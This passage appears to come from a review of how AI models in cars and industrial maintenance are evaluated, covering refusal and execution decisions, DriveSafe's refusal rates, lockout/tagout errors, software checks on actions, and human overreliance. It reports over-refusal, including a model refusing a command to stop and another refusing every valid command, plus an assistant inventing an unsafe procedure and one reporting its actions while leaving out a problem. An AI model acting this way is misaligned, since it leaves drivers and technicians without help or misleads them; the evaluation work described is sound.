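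*Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) put as many of the rules as possible into ordinary program code, so that following them did not depend on the model's recall. For example, if a lookup returned "unknown" and the model tried to use that value, the program stopped and told the driver that the information was missing. Using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the system scored 60% on the hidden tasks, compared with 13.3% for the organisers' basic version of the same model. It was also fast, at about three seconds for a typical task.

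The runner-up in Matveev's part of the competition had just as many successful runs, 57 out of 90, but scored only 50%. Its successes were spread over more tasks, so it solved fewer tasks in all three runs. Average success rates alone would not have distinguished the two systems.

Code works well for rules that depend on facts the car already records, such as whether the fog lights are on. Matveev's system passed 96% of the public hallucination tasks in all three runs. Code is less useful when a driver says "the beams", because the model still has to interpret what she means.

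### Deciding whether to carry out a command

CAR-bench tests whole conversations. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, tested only the decision an assistant makes before it acts. They wrote 202 scenarios, each with a command, a speaker, the state of the car and a list of available tools. The model had to choose one of seven decisions:

| Decision | Scenarios | When it is right |
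|---|---|---|
| Execute | 41 | The command is clear, safe and authorised |
| Refuse | 57 | It is unsafe, or the speaker has no authority |
| Clarify | 20 | It is ambiguous or incomplete |
| Ask for confirmation | 20 | It may be fine, but affects safety, access or privacy |
| Leave to manual control | 20 | The driver should do it herself |
| Emergency response | 16 | Someone needs urgent help |
| No tool call | 28 | The car lacks the function |

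The right response to a command can depend on the situation. If a passenger says "unlock all doors" in a parked car, the assistant should ask for confirmation, but at highway speed it should refuse.

The researchers counted how often each model's decision matched their own. They also counted how often a model executed a command when another decision was right, and how often it refused a command it should have executed.

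| Model | Agreement | Wrongly executed, of 161 | Wrongly refused, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general safety instructions only | 28.2% | 0 | 41 |

The last row shows that a single error rate can be misleading. The model never made the error that the researchers consider most important, wrongly executing a command, but it refused every command that it should have carried out. Its agreement of 28.2% (57 out of 202) is the same score a program would get by refusing everything. Detailed rules made the model more useful, but it then wrongly executed six commands.

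Even the three strongest models wrongly executed two or three commands. Two errors in 161 commands is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.15% to 4.4%. There are too few errors to tell which of the three models makes this error least often. All three recognised all 16 emergencies, but a model that misses as many as a fifth of emergencies could do the same by luck.

The interval is also calculated as if the 161 scenarios were a random sample of the commands a car should not execute at once, but the researchers wrote them to test difficult boundaries. Afroze and colleagues warn against reading their error rates as the chance of an incident on the road. The count also gives every error equal weight, although unlocking a door at speed is worse than skipping a confirmation in a parked car.

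In other ways the test was easier than real driving. The model received a correct transcript and was told who was speaking, whereas GMC admits that Gemini can't distinguish the driver from a passenger. Without independent reviewers, the researchers also determined which decisions counted as correct, and some of their choices are debatable.

Afroze and colleagues recommend that separate software, rather than the language model, make the final decision by checking the car's state and the speaker's permissions before any action. Matveev's results support this approach, at least for rules that a programmer can write down exactly.

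### Cautious instructions and better judgement

When a developer tells a model to be careful, it may get better at recognising unsafe requests, or it may just refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It needs only the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, H, and the share of safe requests that it refuses, F:

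discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A high d′ means the model distinguishes well between safe and unsafe requests. A low c means it refuses readily.

The researchers tested 13 models on general requests, not ones about driving. The average c was 0.30 when instructions stressed refusing and 0.55 when they stressed answering, and every model had a lower c under the refusal instructions. The effects on d′ were much smaller and differed between models. For example, a model with a d′ of 2.4 would refuse about 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones at a c of 0.55, compared with about 82% and 7% at a c of 0.30.

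The finding is less certain for two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because each answered only about 30 requests. Earlier research on differences between models is consistent with the finding. According to *PowerBench* (2026), two tests of refusal found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones.

Over-refusal, the refusal of reasonable requests, can be dangerous in a car. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four language models in a system that turns spoken commands into instructions for the vehicle. One model refused when told to stop. The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not measure how often they do.

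Over-refusal may also be common in ordinary use. Negi and colleagues tested a carmaker's prototype and counted each type of failure separately. When the simulated user was not trying to cause trouble, the judge found an unjustified refusal in 28% of conversations, an unresolved ambiguity in 12% and a safety violation in 2.5%. When the simulated user deliberately asked for something dangerous or distracting, the most common failure was an unjustified refusal. The judge may have mislabelled some of these refusals, since refusing a dangerous request is often right.

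### DriveSafe and its refusal rates

*DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) measures only refusal. It lists 129 risks of driving assistants in four groups (technical, business, societal and ethical), with one prompt for each risk. All the prompts describe unsafe situations, so the researchers expected a good model to refuse or direct the user to something safer. Two people labelled every response.

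Refusal rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4o mini to 86% for Claude 3 Haiku, both on societal risks. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models often fail to refuse unsafe requests about driving. But most of the six models were small, and all are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants in new cars.

The number of prompts behind these percentages is also unclear. The rates for technical risks are all multiples of 1/31 (19.35% is 6 out of 31, and 58.06% is 18 out of 31). The business rates fit 12 prompts, the societal rates fit seven, and all but one of the ethical rates fit ten, which makes 60 prompts in total, not 129. The exception, Llama's ethical rate of 14.28%, is one in seven and may be a copying error. Larger groups could produce some of the same percentages, but only if the counts for every model shared a common factor. Each prompt went to all six models, according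 to the appendix, which does not explain the difference.

If the societal group had only seven prompts, a single response would change a model's rate by 14 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's 0% would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 40%. Kumar and colleagues sensibly say that they intended the results only to check that the prompts were realistic and difficult, not to rank models.

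A low refusal rate does not prove that the prompts are good. A model may answer because it missed the danger or because answering was appropriate. The paper's list of risks includes false refusal, excessive caution and a lack of clarifying questions. If a prompt is meant to reveal one of these faults, scoring it by refusal could reward the fault.

### When a driver needs an answer

There are good reasons to measure refusal. Some requests have no acceptable answer, such as asking how to stop the car from detecting that the driver is reading. Refusals are also short, and two people can usually agree, without consulting a manual, on whether a model refused. A driver can't easily check what the assistant tells her, so an assistant that can't identify a fault may do less harm by saying nothing about it.

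Whether an assistant should answer or decline depends partly on what happens to a driver who gets no answer. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer would cause harm W, getting no answer would cause harm N, and the answer has a probability p of being wrong. If a right answer causes no harm, answering is better on average when p × W is less than N. If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as none, the assistant should decline whenever its answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. N is close to zero when a driver asks how to pair a phone, because she can wait, but it is large when her brakes may be failing, because without help she may keep driving.

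A third option is to tell her to slow down gently, stop somewhere safe and then check the brakes. This advice is useful even if the assistant does not know what caused the light, but DriveSafe's definition of a refusal does not make clear how to score it. A refusal may redirect the driver to a safer alternative but must not contain "actionable driving guidance", and telling someone to pull over is both. Clarifying questions are also hard to score. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that standard tests often count them as refusals, so an assistant that asked about the parking brake could get the same score as one that declined to help.

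A more detailed scale would avoid this. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants that see video from the user's point of view, has separate labels for a refusal, a warning or safe alternative, an answer that misses the danger, and a failure for other reasons. It also asks the model separately who could be hurt, how, and with what result. This matters because a model can refuse without understanding the risk. In a car, such a model might refuse to discuss brakes at all.

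Even an honest admission can leave a driver without the help she needs. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a driver whose windows are fogging up asks the assistant to turn on the front defroster. The rules also require the assistant to raise the fan speed, but the fan is off and the researchers have removed the tool for controlling it. GPT-5.5 turned on the defroster and the air conditioning, and reported this without mentioning the fan. When given notes from earlier runs, it left the defroster off and explained that it couldn't control the fan, which is the response that CAR-bench rewards. It didn't suggest in either case that the driver turn up the fan by hand.

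## Assistants for people who operate and repair machines

Most drivers ask short questions and get short answers, but a technician is more likely to ask for a procedure, such as how to remove a pump, and then follow it with her hands inside the machine. One wrong step can injure her, and the assistant is more likely to get a step wrong in a longer procedure.

### What operators and technicians ask

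Operators ask why a machine is running hot and how to start it up or shut it down safely. Technicians ask for repair steps, tightening limits and safety rules. *CAMB* (2025), a set of test questions on civil aviation maintenance, covers describing a fault, locating the affected system, tracing the cause, using the manual and recommending a repair. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information aircraft mechanics need into procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications.

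Ha and colleagues cite research showing that aircraft technicians spend 20% to 40% of their time looking up information. For one job on a connector in an Airbus A320's anti-skid system, technicians needed 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. Partly for this reason, some start work without reading the manual in full. An assistant that makes occasional mistakes would be worse than the manual, but it could therefore still be safer than a technician's memory.

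Workplaces have protections that cars lack. Operators have training, employers usually provide written procedures, and a supervisor may have to approve dangerous work. A technician can also put down her tools and reread an answer.

Other differences make the work more dangerous. A machine can hold energy after someone switches it off, for instance in compressed air or springs, or in a raised load. Noise can garble a spoken question or drown out a warning. A technician in thick gloves may struggle to scroll back to a step she has forgotten.

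### Isolating a machine before repair

Before repairing a machine, workers cut it off from every source of energy and lock its switches and valves so that nobody can turn it back on. They also attach tags warning others not to touch the controls. This procedure is called lockout/tagout. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, includes a sample procedure in its standard on hazardous energy, 29 CFR 1910.147.

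Suppose a technician has to clear a jam in a press that has an electric motor and a heavy ram moved by compressed air. Under OSHA's sample procedure, she does the following:

1. She tells everyone who works with the press that she is about to shut it down and lock it.
2. She looks up what kinds of energy the press uses, their dangers and how to control them.
3. She stops the press with its normal controls.
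4. She opens the electrical disconnect switch and closes the air supply valve.
5. She puts her own lock on each of them.
6. She releases the air left in the lines and blocks the raised ram so that it can't fall.
7. She makes sure that nobody is in the way, presses the start button to check that nothing moves, and returns the control to "off".

She puts the press back into service in five more steps. She checks that it is intact and free of tools, that everyone is clear, and that the controls are off. She then removes the locks and restores the energy, and tells her colleagues that the press is ready.

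If an assistant leaves out step 6, the ram may move when she frees the jam. The test in step 7 might not warn her, because a press without electricity may stay still even if its cylinder contains air.

An assistant can give every step correctly but in the wrong order. If it tells a technician to release the air before closing the supply valve, the lines can fill up again. A checker that compares each step with the manual separately would miss this error.

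An invented step can sound like good practice. For example, an assistant might replace a step in a repair procedure with "press the emergency stop to isolate the machine". An emergency stop normally acts on the control circuit and leaves the supply connected, and OSHA does not count push buttons as energy-isolating devices. If a colleague resets the button or the circuit develops a fault, the machine could start while someone is working on it.

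Ha and colleagues' assistant made two of these errors in a single answer about removing a radio antenna from a Cessna 172, a small aeroplane. The manual has three steps: turn off the master switch, remove four screws and their washers, and pull the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect its cable. The assistant left out the switch and put disconnecting the cable first, describing this as the way to isolate the antenna electrically. The mechanic cannot reach the connector until the screws are out. The search had missed the page with the procedure and returned the next page, which had only a diagram, so the model made up a procedure from that.

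### How errors accumulate over a procedure

A high accuracy per step can still produce many flawed procedures. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, explain this with a simple formula, in which p is the chance that a step is correct and n is the number of steps:

P(all steps correct) = pⁿ

OSHA's sample procedure has 12 steps, including the five for putting the machine back into service. If an assistant is 98% accurate per step, the chance that it gets all 12 right is 0.98¹², or 78%. To get every step right in 99% of 12-step procedures, it would need to be about 99.92% accurate per step.

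Testers have to measure accuracy against all the steps the procedure requires, not just the steps in the answer. If an assistant gives 11 correct steps of a 12-step procedure and leaves one out, its accuracy is 11 out of 12, even though everything it wrote is correct.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. This assumption fails when one cause affects many steps. Suppose an assistant retrieves the manual for the wrong machine 2% of the time and then gets all 12 steps wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Its accuracy per step is still 98%, but 98% of its procedures are now completely correct.

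Freeman and colleagues suggest that clustered errors can also push the share of correct procedures below the formula's result. The drop must be small if 98% is the average accuracy over all steps. An average of 0.24 errors per procedure can affect at most 24% of procedures, so at least 76% must be correct, which is close to the formula's 78%. Clustered errors affect fewer procedures, but they may be harder to notice because a complete procedure for the wrong machine can make sense.

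### What the written tests measured

Most evaluations of assistants for industry and aviation score text that nobody acts on. In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, for example, Singh, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that answers from manufacturers' manuals and safety regulations, including OSHA's lockout standard. They wrote questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a collaborative robot (a robot arm that can work beside people), and safety professionals and researchers reviewed the questions. The published results cover the 60 questions about the robot.

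The researchers compared 24 versions of the assistant, combining six search methods, two sizes of GPT-5 model, and either three or seven retrieved passages. An LLM judge marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The best version answered 52 of the 60 questions correctly, or 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 93%. This range is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same questions to pick the best of the 24 versions. The search method mattered more than the model size. Average accuracy ranged from 50% to 77% across search methods, but was 62% with one model and 73% with the other.

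The score does not measure how safely the assistant would guide a repair, because it counts every wrong answer equally and some questions asked only for simple facts, such as what a pinch hazard is or which ports the robot has. Eleven experts also compared answers from the two best versions on ten questions. They preferred the eventual winner in 45 of 110 comparisons and the other version in 29, and called the rest ties. Singh and colleagues take this as support for the judge's scores, but an expert can prefer one answer even when both are unsafe.

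No front-line operators took part. The chatbot took about ten seconds to give a complete answer. The researchers say it is for information and training, not for time-critical actions such as an emergency stop or a lockout. They recommend that future studies measure how often people accept its wrong advice and ignore its correct advice.

Ha and colleagues also tested their Cessna assistant without asking mechanics to use it. A language model wrote 400 questions from the 961-page manual, and four specialists, two of them certified technicians with experience of the aircraft, reviewed and corrected them. The assistant's search ranked a correct page first for 69% of the questions, and its top five results included 93% of the correct pages. It did worst on diagrams, where the top five included 84%.

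GPT-4.1 then answered 100 of the questions from the retrieved pages. The researchers scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close the words of two texts are in meaning. The average score was 0.87 out of 1, which they describe as high agreement with the manual. One answer gave the correct tightening range, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, but scored slightly below average, probably because it was wordier than the reference. Specification questions also had the lowest average score of the four types, even though the search found the right page for all of them. BERTScore is a poor way to check whether an answer omits a switch, because it can mark down a correct answer for extra words.

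Models that diagnose faults can be sensitive to wording. Damarla and Zhu also gave their multiple-choice test on machine faults to a small language model. Training on similar questions raised its accuracy from 55% to 88%, but the trained model scored 43% on a version of the test with changes such as reordered options and reworded questions. Operators describe faults in their own words, so the lower figure may be closer to the accuracy they would get, though the researchers did not test the model with operators.

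### Getting the same answer twice

Freeman and colleagues, who work at the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies, tested ways to make a model's answers more consistent. They compared five methods with a plain prompt, using GPT-5 both to write the answers and to judge which was better. They ran each method 100 times on the same task. Two of the four tasks concerned heating and cooling systems, and two concerned software.

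The most successful method added an explanation to raw sensor data. For example, along with "CHW-V-01" and the value 100, the model was given the information that this was a chilled-water valve that should normally be 20% to 80% open. The judge preferred the answer produced with the added explanation in all 100 runs. A human reviewer who checked 20 of these runs agreed that the answers were more useful but found the judge too lenient about wordiness.

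In another method, the model first extracted the facts from a request and then wrote its answer from those facts alone. The judge rated the result worse in 41 runs and better in 34. The answers often left out requirements that applied to the whole plan, such as monitoring and security. Many safety warnings also apply to a whole procedure, so an assistant that summarises a manual before answering might leave them out too.

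A third method repeated the request until two answers in a row were similar. The judge usually preferred the later answer to the first, but two similar answers can leave out the same thing. If a technician asks again and hears the same procedure, the assistant is being consistent but may still be wrong.

Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that a better verdict from the judge does not mean an answer is correct. They scored only text, and no technician used it to carry out a procedure.

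### An assistant for a reactor test rig

Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, connected GPT-4o to a real test rig. The rig imitates a small reactor with circulating liquid and uses electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The model receives the rig's sensor readings and a forecast from a digital twin, a computer simulation of the rig. It can advise an operator but has no tools to control the rig.

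The paper prints one full exchange, in which the rig is idle and a user asks what will happen if the power is increased. The model recommends withdrawing the control rod gradually from fully inserted to about 66%. It correctly repeats the temperature limits of 80 °C for the loops and 200 °C for the heaters.

The model also treats the forecast, which describes the rig after the increase, as what the rig should be doing already. It concludes that the heaters are "not operating at the required power level" because they are at 27 °C instead of about 90 °C, but idle heaters are supposed to be cold. An operator who trusted this diagnosis could waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

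Lim and colleagues praise the model for advising the user to move the rod in 5% steps with 30-second pauses, but the answer printed in the paper contains no such advice. They also report no accuracy scores for the model's answers. They say the assistant reduces cognitive load, but they did not measure workload or test the assistant with operators.

### Experiments with pilots and other users

Few experiments have tested these systems with the people who would use them. A limited search of research papers found one with licensed pilots and none in which working machine operators, aircraft mechanics or control-room staff acted on a language model's advice.

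In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight pilots in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter cockpit. Each pilot went through nine preflight checklist procedures three times: once with only the checklist and error alerts, once with added guidance in a randomly chosen form, and once with guidance that a small language model adapted to the pilot's mental workload. The guidance could be text, speech or a ghostly hand pointing at the next control. The researchers estimated workload with a headband-like sensor that uses infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

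With the adapted guidance, software classified the load on the pilots' working memory as optimal more often than with the checklist alone. But the pilots also made significantly more errors with the guidance, and their error rate was about 36% lower with just the checklist. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made pilots complacent, while the checklist kept them concentrating. The paper's abstract reports that the guidance also saved time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

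Eight pilots are too few to settle whether such guidance causes errors, and chance could explain part of the difference. The result is still a good reason to measure errors as well as workload. The experiment did not test what pilots do with bad advice, because the model adapted instructions that the researchers had written in advance.

Two related studies compare conversational assistants with graphical displays for industrial decisions. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 people from two universities, 18 of whom had studied computer science. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures the accuracy, speed and self-rated mental workload of 234 manufacturing managers. Managers make decisions that affect safety, but at a screen they are not exposed to the noise, time pressure or moving parts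 that an operator faces.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) comes closer to an operator's work. Researchers split 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups that responded to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support. One group had an AI decision-support system. This design would also suit tests of a conversational assistant, because it records whether people respond correctly to an alarm and not just whether the advice was correct. Researchers could give one group an assistant that sometimes recommends the wrong valve.

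### Checking an action before it happens

When an assistant can operate equipment, engineers can add separate software to check its proposed actions before the machine carries them out. The software can test each action against the interlocks that many machines already have, which block an action unless a condition is met. For example, an interlock may keep a press from starting while its guard is open. The software can also test the action against the plant's operating limits, such as a maximum temperature or tank level.

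Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built such a system for handling faults in process plants. Monitoring software without a language model detects the fault. One language model then chooses a state for the plant to move to, and another proposes the pump, valve or control settings. A simulation predicts the result, and ordinary program code checks it against the interlocks and limits. If the proposal fails, the models receive the reason and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over.

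The researchers tested it on two simulated plants, running each fault ten times per model. In a plant that mixes liquids, GPT-4.1-mini handled the fault in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, which appear to include ten runs without a fault. In a chemical reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. No operator took part in finding these plans, and the researchers did not run them on a physical plant.

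In the mixing plant, GPT-4o-mini never left out a necessary pump or valve, but it sometimes activated extra ones. When the main pump was wearing out, 71 of the 184 components the model activated were unnecessary. Software can catch an extra action more easily than an omission, by comparing the proposed actions with a list of permitted ones.

A failed run was not necessarily dangerous. In the reactor tests, the researchers counted a run as a failure if the models used up their attempts and a fixed backup policy took over, even if the plant could keep operating. The main advantage of this design is that safety depends on the rules and the simulation rather than on the model being right every time. However, Vyas and colleagues note that the simulation can check an action only against faults that someone has already modelled. The simulation can also be inaccurate under normal conditions. In one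 example from Lim and colleagues' rig, a fast version of the digital twin predicted electrical power 42% below the true value.

The method is also slow, taking 33 to 52 seconds on average to handle a fault, depending on the plant and model. This may be fast enough for a tank that fills slowly, but not for emergencies that need a response in milliseconds.

A software check on commands can't stop a technician from carrying out an unsafe instruction by hand. If an assistant tells her to open a pressurised pipe, she can do it with a spanner, and no command passes through the software. Lockout may make this limitation worse, because cutting the power to a machine can also switch off the sensors that the checking program needs.

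Some partial checks are still possible. Software could compare the assistant's answer with the employer's approved procedure before the technician hears it, and reject it if step 6 is missing or out of order. If the pressure sensor has its own power supply, the assistant could withhold the next step until the reading falls to zero. But a sensor on the supply line can read zero while air remains trapped in the cylinder. Neither check can confirm that the technician has blocked the ram.

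## Why people act on wrong answers

People often reject an assistant's right answers and follow its wrong ones, so its score on a written test does not reliably predict what happens to its users. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public used leading language models to identify an illness and decide what to do about it. These participants did worse than the same models did alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary sources of information. A carmaker that tests only its assistant's answers could therefore misjudge how much the assistant helps drivers.

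### Trust and reliance

A driver trusts her assistant if she believes it will help her, and she relies on it when she does what it advises. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. For example, a driver with no other information may follow advice she distrusts.

In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two mistakes people make with automation such as autopilots and alarms. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, for example by no longer monitoring it. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would help, often because it has given false alarms. Overreliance on an assistant's advice is a form of misuse.

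John Lee and Katrina See proposed in 2004 that the aim should be calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. They also pointed out that trust can be more or less specific to a system's individual functions. If an assistant is excellent on restaurants but poor on warning lights, a driver who trusts it equally on both will trust it too much or too little on at least one.

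A driver can act on a wrong answer even when her trust in an assistant matches its accuracy. If it is right about warning lights 90% of the time and she trusts it exactly that much, she still can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

Many researchers measure trust with questionnaires, which are cheap and easy to compare. Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, showed 45 experienced drivers images and videos of three dangerous situations, such as an overturned lorry ahead. The drivers wrote down what they would do, then read what a system based on GPT-4 recommended. Their average trust score rose from 50.7 to 60.0. But they weren't driving and didn't have to choose between the system's advice and their own plan. The higher score doesn't show whether they would follow the system on the road or notice a bad recommendation.

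People also follow advisers they rate poorly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one group learned that an assistant had been wrong four times in a row. On the next question, 61% of them still adopted its answer. Afterwards they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

Trust ratings can predict behaviour better when researchers collect them often. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants solved 30 problems with an AI system. After each problem, they learned the right answer and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. The higher the rating, the more often they switched to the AI's answer on the next problem, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. Because these correlations use the average for each level of trust, they overstate how well a rating predicts an individual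 decision.

A trust rating does not show whether someone follows the right advice. In one study, doctors accepted more of an AI's diagnoses, both right and wrong, when they trusted it more. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

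The simplest measure of reliance is how often people agree with the assistant, but a technician who agrees may have known the answer already. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews a better method, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each person answers a question alone, sees the advice, and answers again. The researchers then count only the cases in which following or ignoring the advice determines whether the final answer is right.

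This gives two measures, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out. In words, they are:

relative AI reliance = people who switch to the right answer / people who start out wrong and get right advice

relative self-reliance = people who keep their right answer / people who start out right and get wrong advice

Reliance is fully appropriate when a person follows 100% of the correct advice and rejects 100% of the wrong advice. Someone who follows all advice scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, and someone who ignores all advice does the reverse.

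Suppose 100 technicians each judge whether a machine is safe to open, and 60 judge correctly. They then consult an assistant that is right 80% of the time. The manufacturer tries two versions that give the same advice, one in a plain style and the other in a more confident style. The table shows how many technicians are right after consulting each version.

| First judgement and advice | Technicians | Right after plain advice | Right after confident advice |
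|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right advice | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong, then right advice | 32 | 16 | 28 |
| Right, then wrong advice | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong, then wrong advice | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 79 |

The confident version raises accuracy from 73% to 79% and relative AI reliance from 50% to 88%. It also raises the share of technicians who give up a right answer for a wrong one from 25% to 75%, and lowers relative self-reliance from 75% to 25%.

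The confident version corrects 12 more technicians and misleads six more. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the errors lead to. If the 12 would only have waited needlessly, and the six now open a pressurized machine, the more accurate version is more dangerous. Final accuracy was still the most common objective measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It was used in 16, compared with ten that reported relative AI reliance and nine that reported relative self-reliance.

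The two measures fit some situations badly because they require people to answer before they get advice. A driver who asks what a red light means may not have an answer. Asking her to guess first would also change what the study measures, because she would think about the question before hearing the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, note that showing the advice together with the question can produce much more overreliance. When people have no view of their own, researchers can still count how often they follow wrong advice.

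### Assistants that are always right or always wrong

A driver may use the same assistant hundreds of times, which should give her a chance to learn how good it is. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn this.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions and said how sure they were. Half were about physics, and the rest were about probability, logic and general facts. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often it persuaded the participant.

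The first two experiments were the same, except that participants learned the right answer after each conversation only in the first. The last question was the one they felt least sure about, and the adviser answered it correctly for about half of them.

The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and used a harder test. The last question was one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant argued for the wrong answer, even if it had been right four times before, so everyone it persuaded gave up a right answer. The fourth experiment always gave feedback, and the adviser was either a language model or another participant.

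This table shows how often the adviser won people over on the last question, depending on its earlier record.

| Experiment | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, unsure participants | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, unsure participants | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, confident and correct participants | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, confident and correct participants | 38% | not tested | 48% |
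| 4: feedback, language model | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People relied much less on a language model that had been wrong if they received feedback, but without feedback the model's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, an assistant that had been wrong every time still talked 48% of one group out of an answer they were nearly certain of. The figure for a good assistant was 38%, but the gap is small enough to be chance, so it does not show that bad assistants persuade people better than good ones.

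Designers should also worry about the 67% of people who accepted the assistant's first error after feedback had shown them that it was right four times in a row. Only 38% of people without feedback accepted the error, and with about 50 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback therefore protects people from an assistant that is often wrong, but it can make them more likely to accept errors from one that is usually right. A driver whose assistant has found her the right petrol station for months may be more likely to accept a wrong answer about her brakes.

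People relied on a language model even without this good record. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors.

Resisting a wrong answer did not make people warier of the assistant that gave it. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded 53% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 83% for the always-right one. Participants had strong views on these questions and often stuck to them. On the last question, where they were unsure, they followed both assistants equally often. Participants may have been confident enough to keep their own answers earlier, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

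People who don't know a subject can find a wrong argument as convincing as a right one. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which an assistant's record could not explain the result. For people who were 90% sure of their first answer, a language model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. For people who were 50% sure, the advantage was about one point. Drivers and technicians mostly ask about things they don't know, which is where arguing for the truth gave the model the least advantage.

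It is unclear how far training would help. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Most participants were students, so the result is weak evidence about a mechanic with 20 years' experience. But the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study also accepted wrong diagnoses in their own field.

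These persuasion rates probably do not apply directly to an ordinary assistant. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements. An in-car assistant that gets a warning light wrong has no such instruction, and it usually gives one short reply instead of arguing. Close to this case, some participants in the third experiment saw only a line stating the supposed right answer. That line persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% for conversations. Participants also had no money or safety at stake, which could have made them less careful than someone with a real brake problem.

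### When a skipped precaution causes no harm

Jones and colleagues told participants the right answer within minutes, but they point out that feedback in ordinary life is often late, unclear or missing. Feedback on physical work can also be misleading.

Suppose an assistant's procedure for clearing a jammed press omits blocking the raised ram, and the ram falls in one of every 1,000 jobs done this way. A technician who follows the procedure 200 times has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of never seeing it fall. Each time she clears the jam, her success seems to confirm that the procedure is complete.

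Her experience then resembles that of the participants who learned that their assistant was always right, although hers has been wrong every time. If she reacts as they did, she will rely on it more, and with more confidence. Jones and colleagues did not test this kind of false confirmation, so the strength of the effect is uncertain. But an accident is a poor way to learn about a missing precaution, because accidents are rare and the lesson may come too late.

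The driver with the red brake light has the same problem on a smaller scale. If she releases the parking brake, drives home and stops normally, she still doesn't know whether the brake fluid is low, but she may remember the assistant's answer as correct.

Users can't reliably tell from the outcome that an answer left something out, but other people can tell them. A supervisor who checks the press before work starts can tell the technician that the ram is not blocked, even if it would not have fallen that day. The assistant's developer could also compare past answers with the manual and send users corrections.

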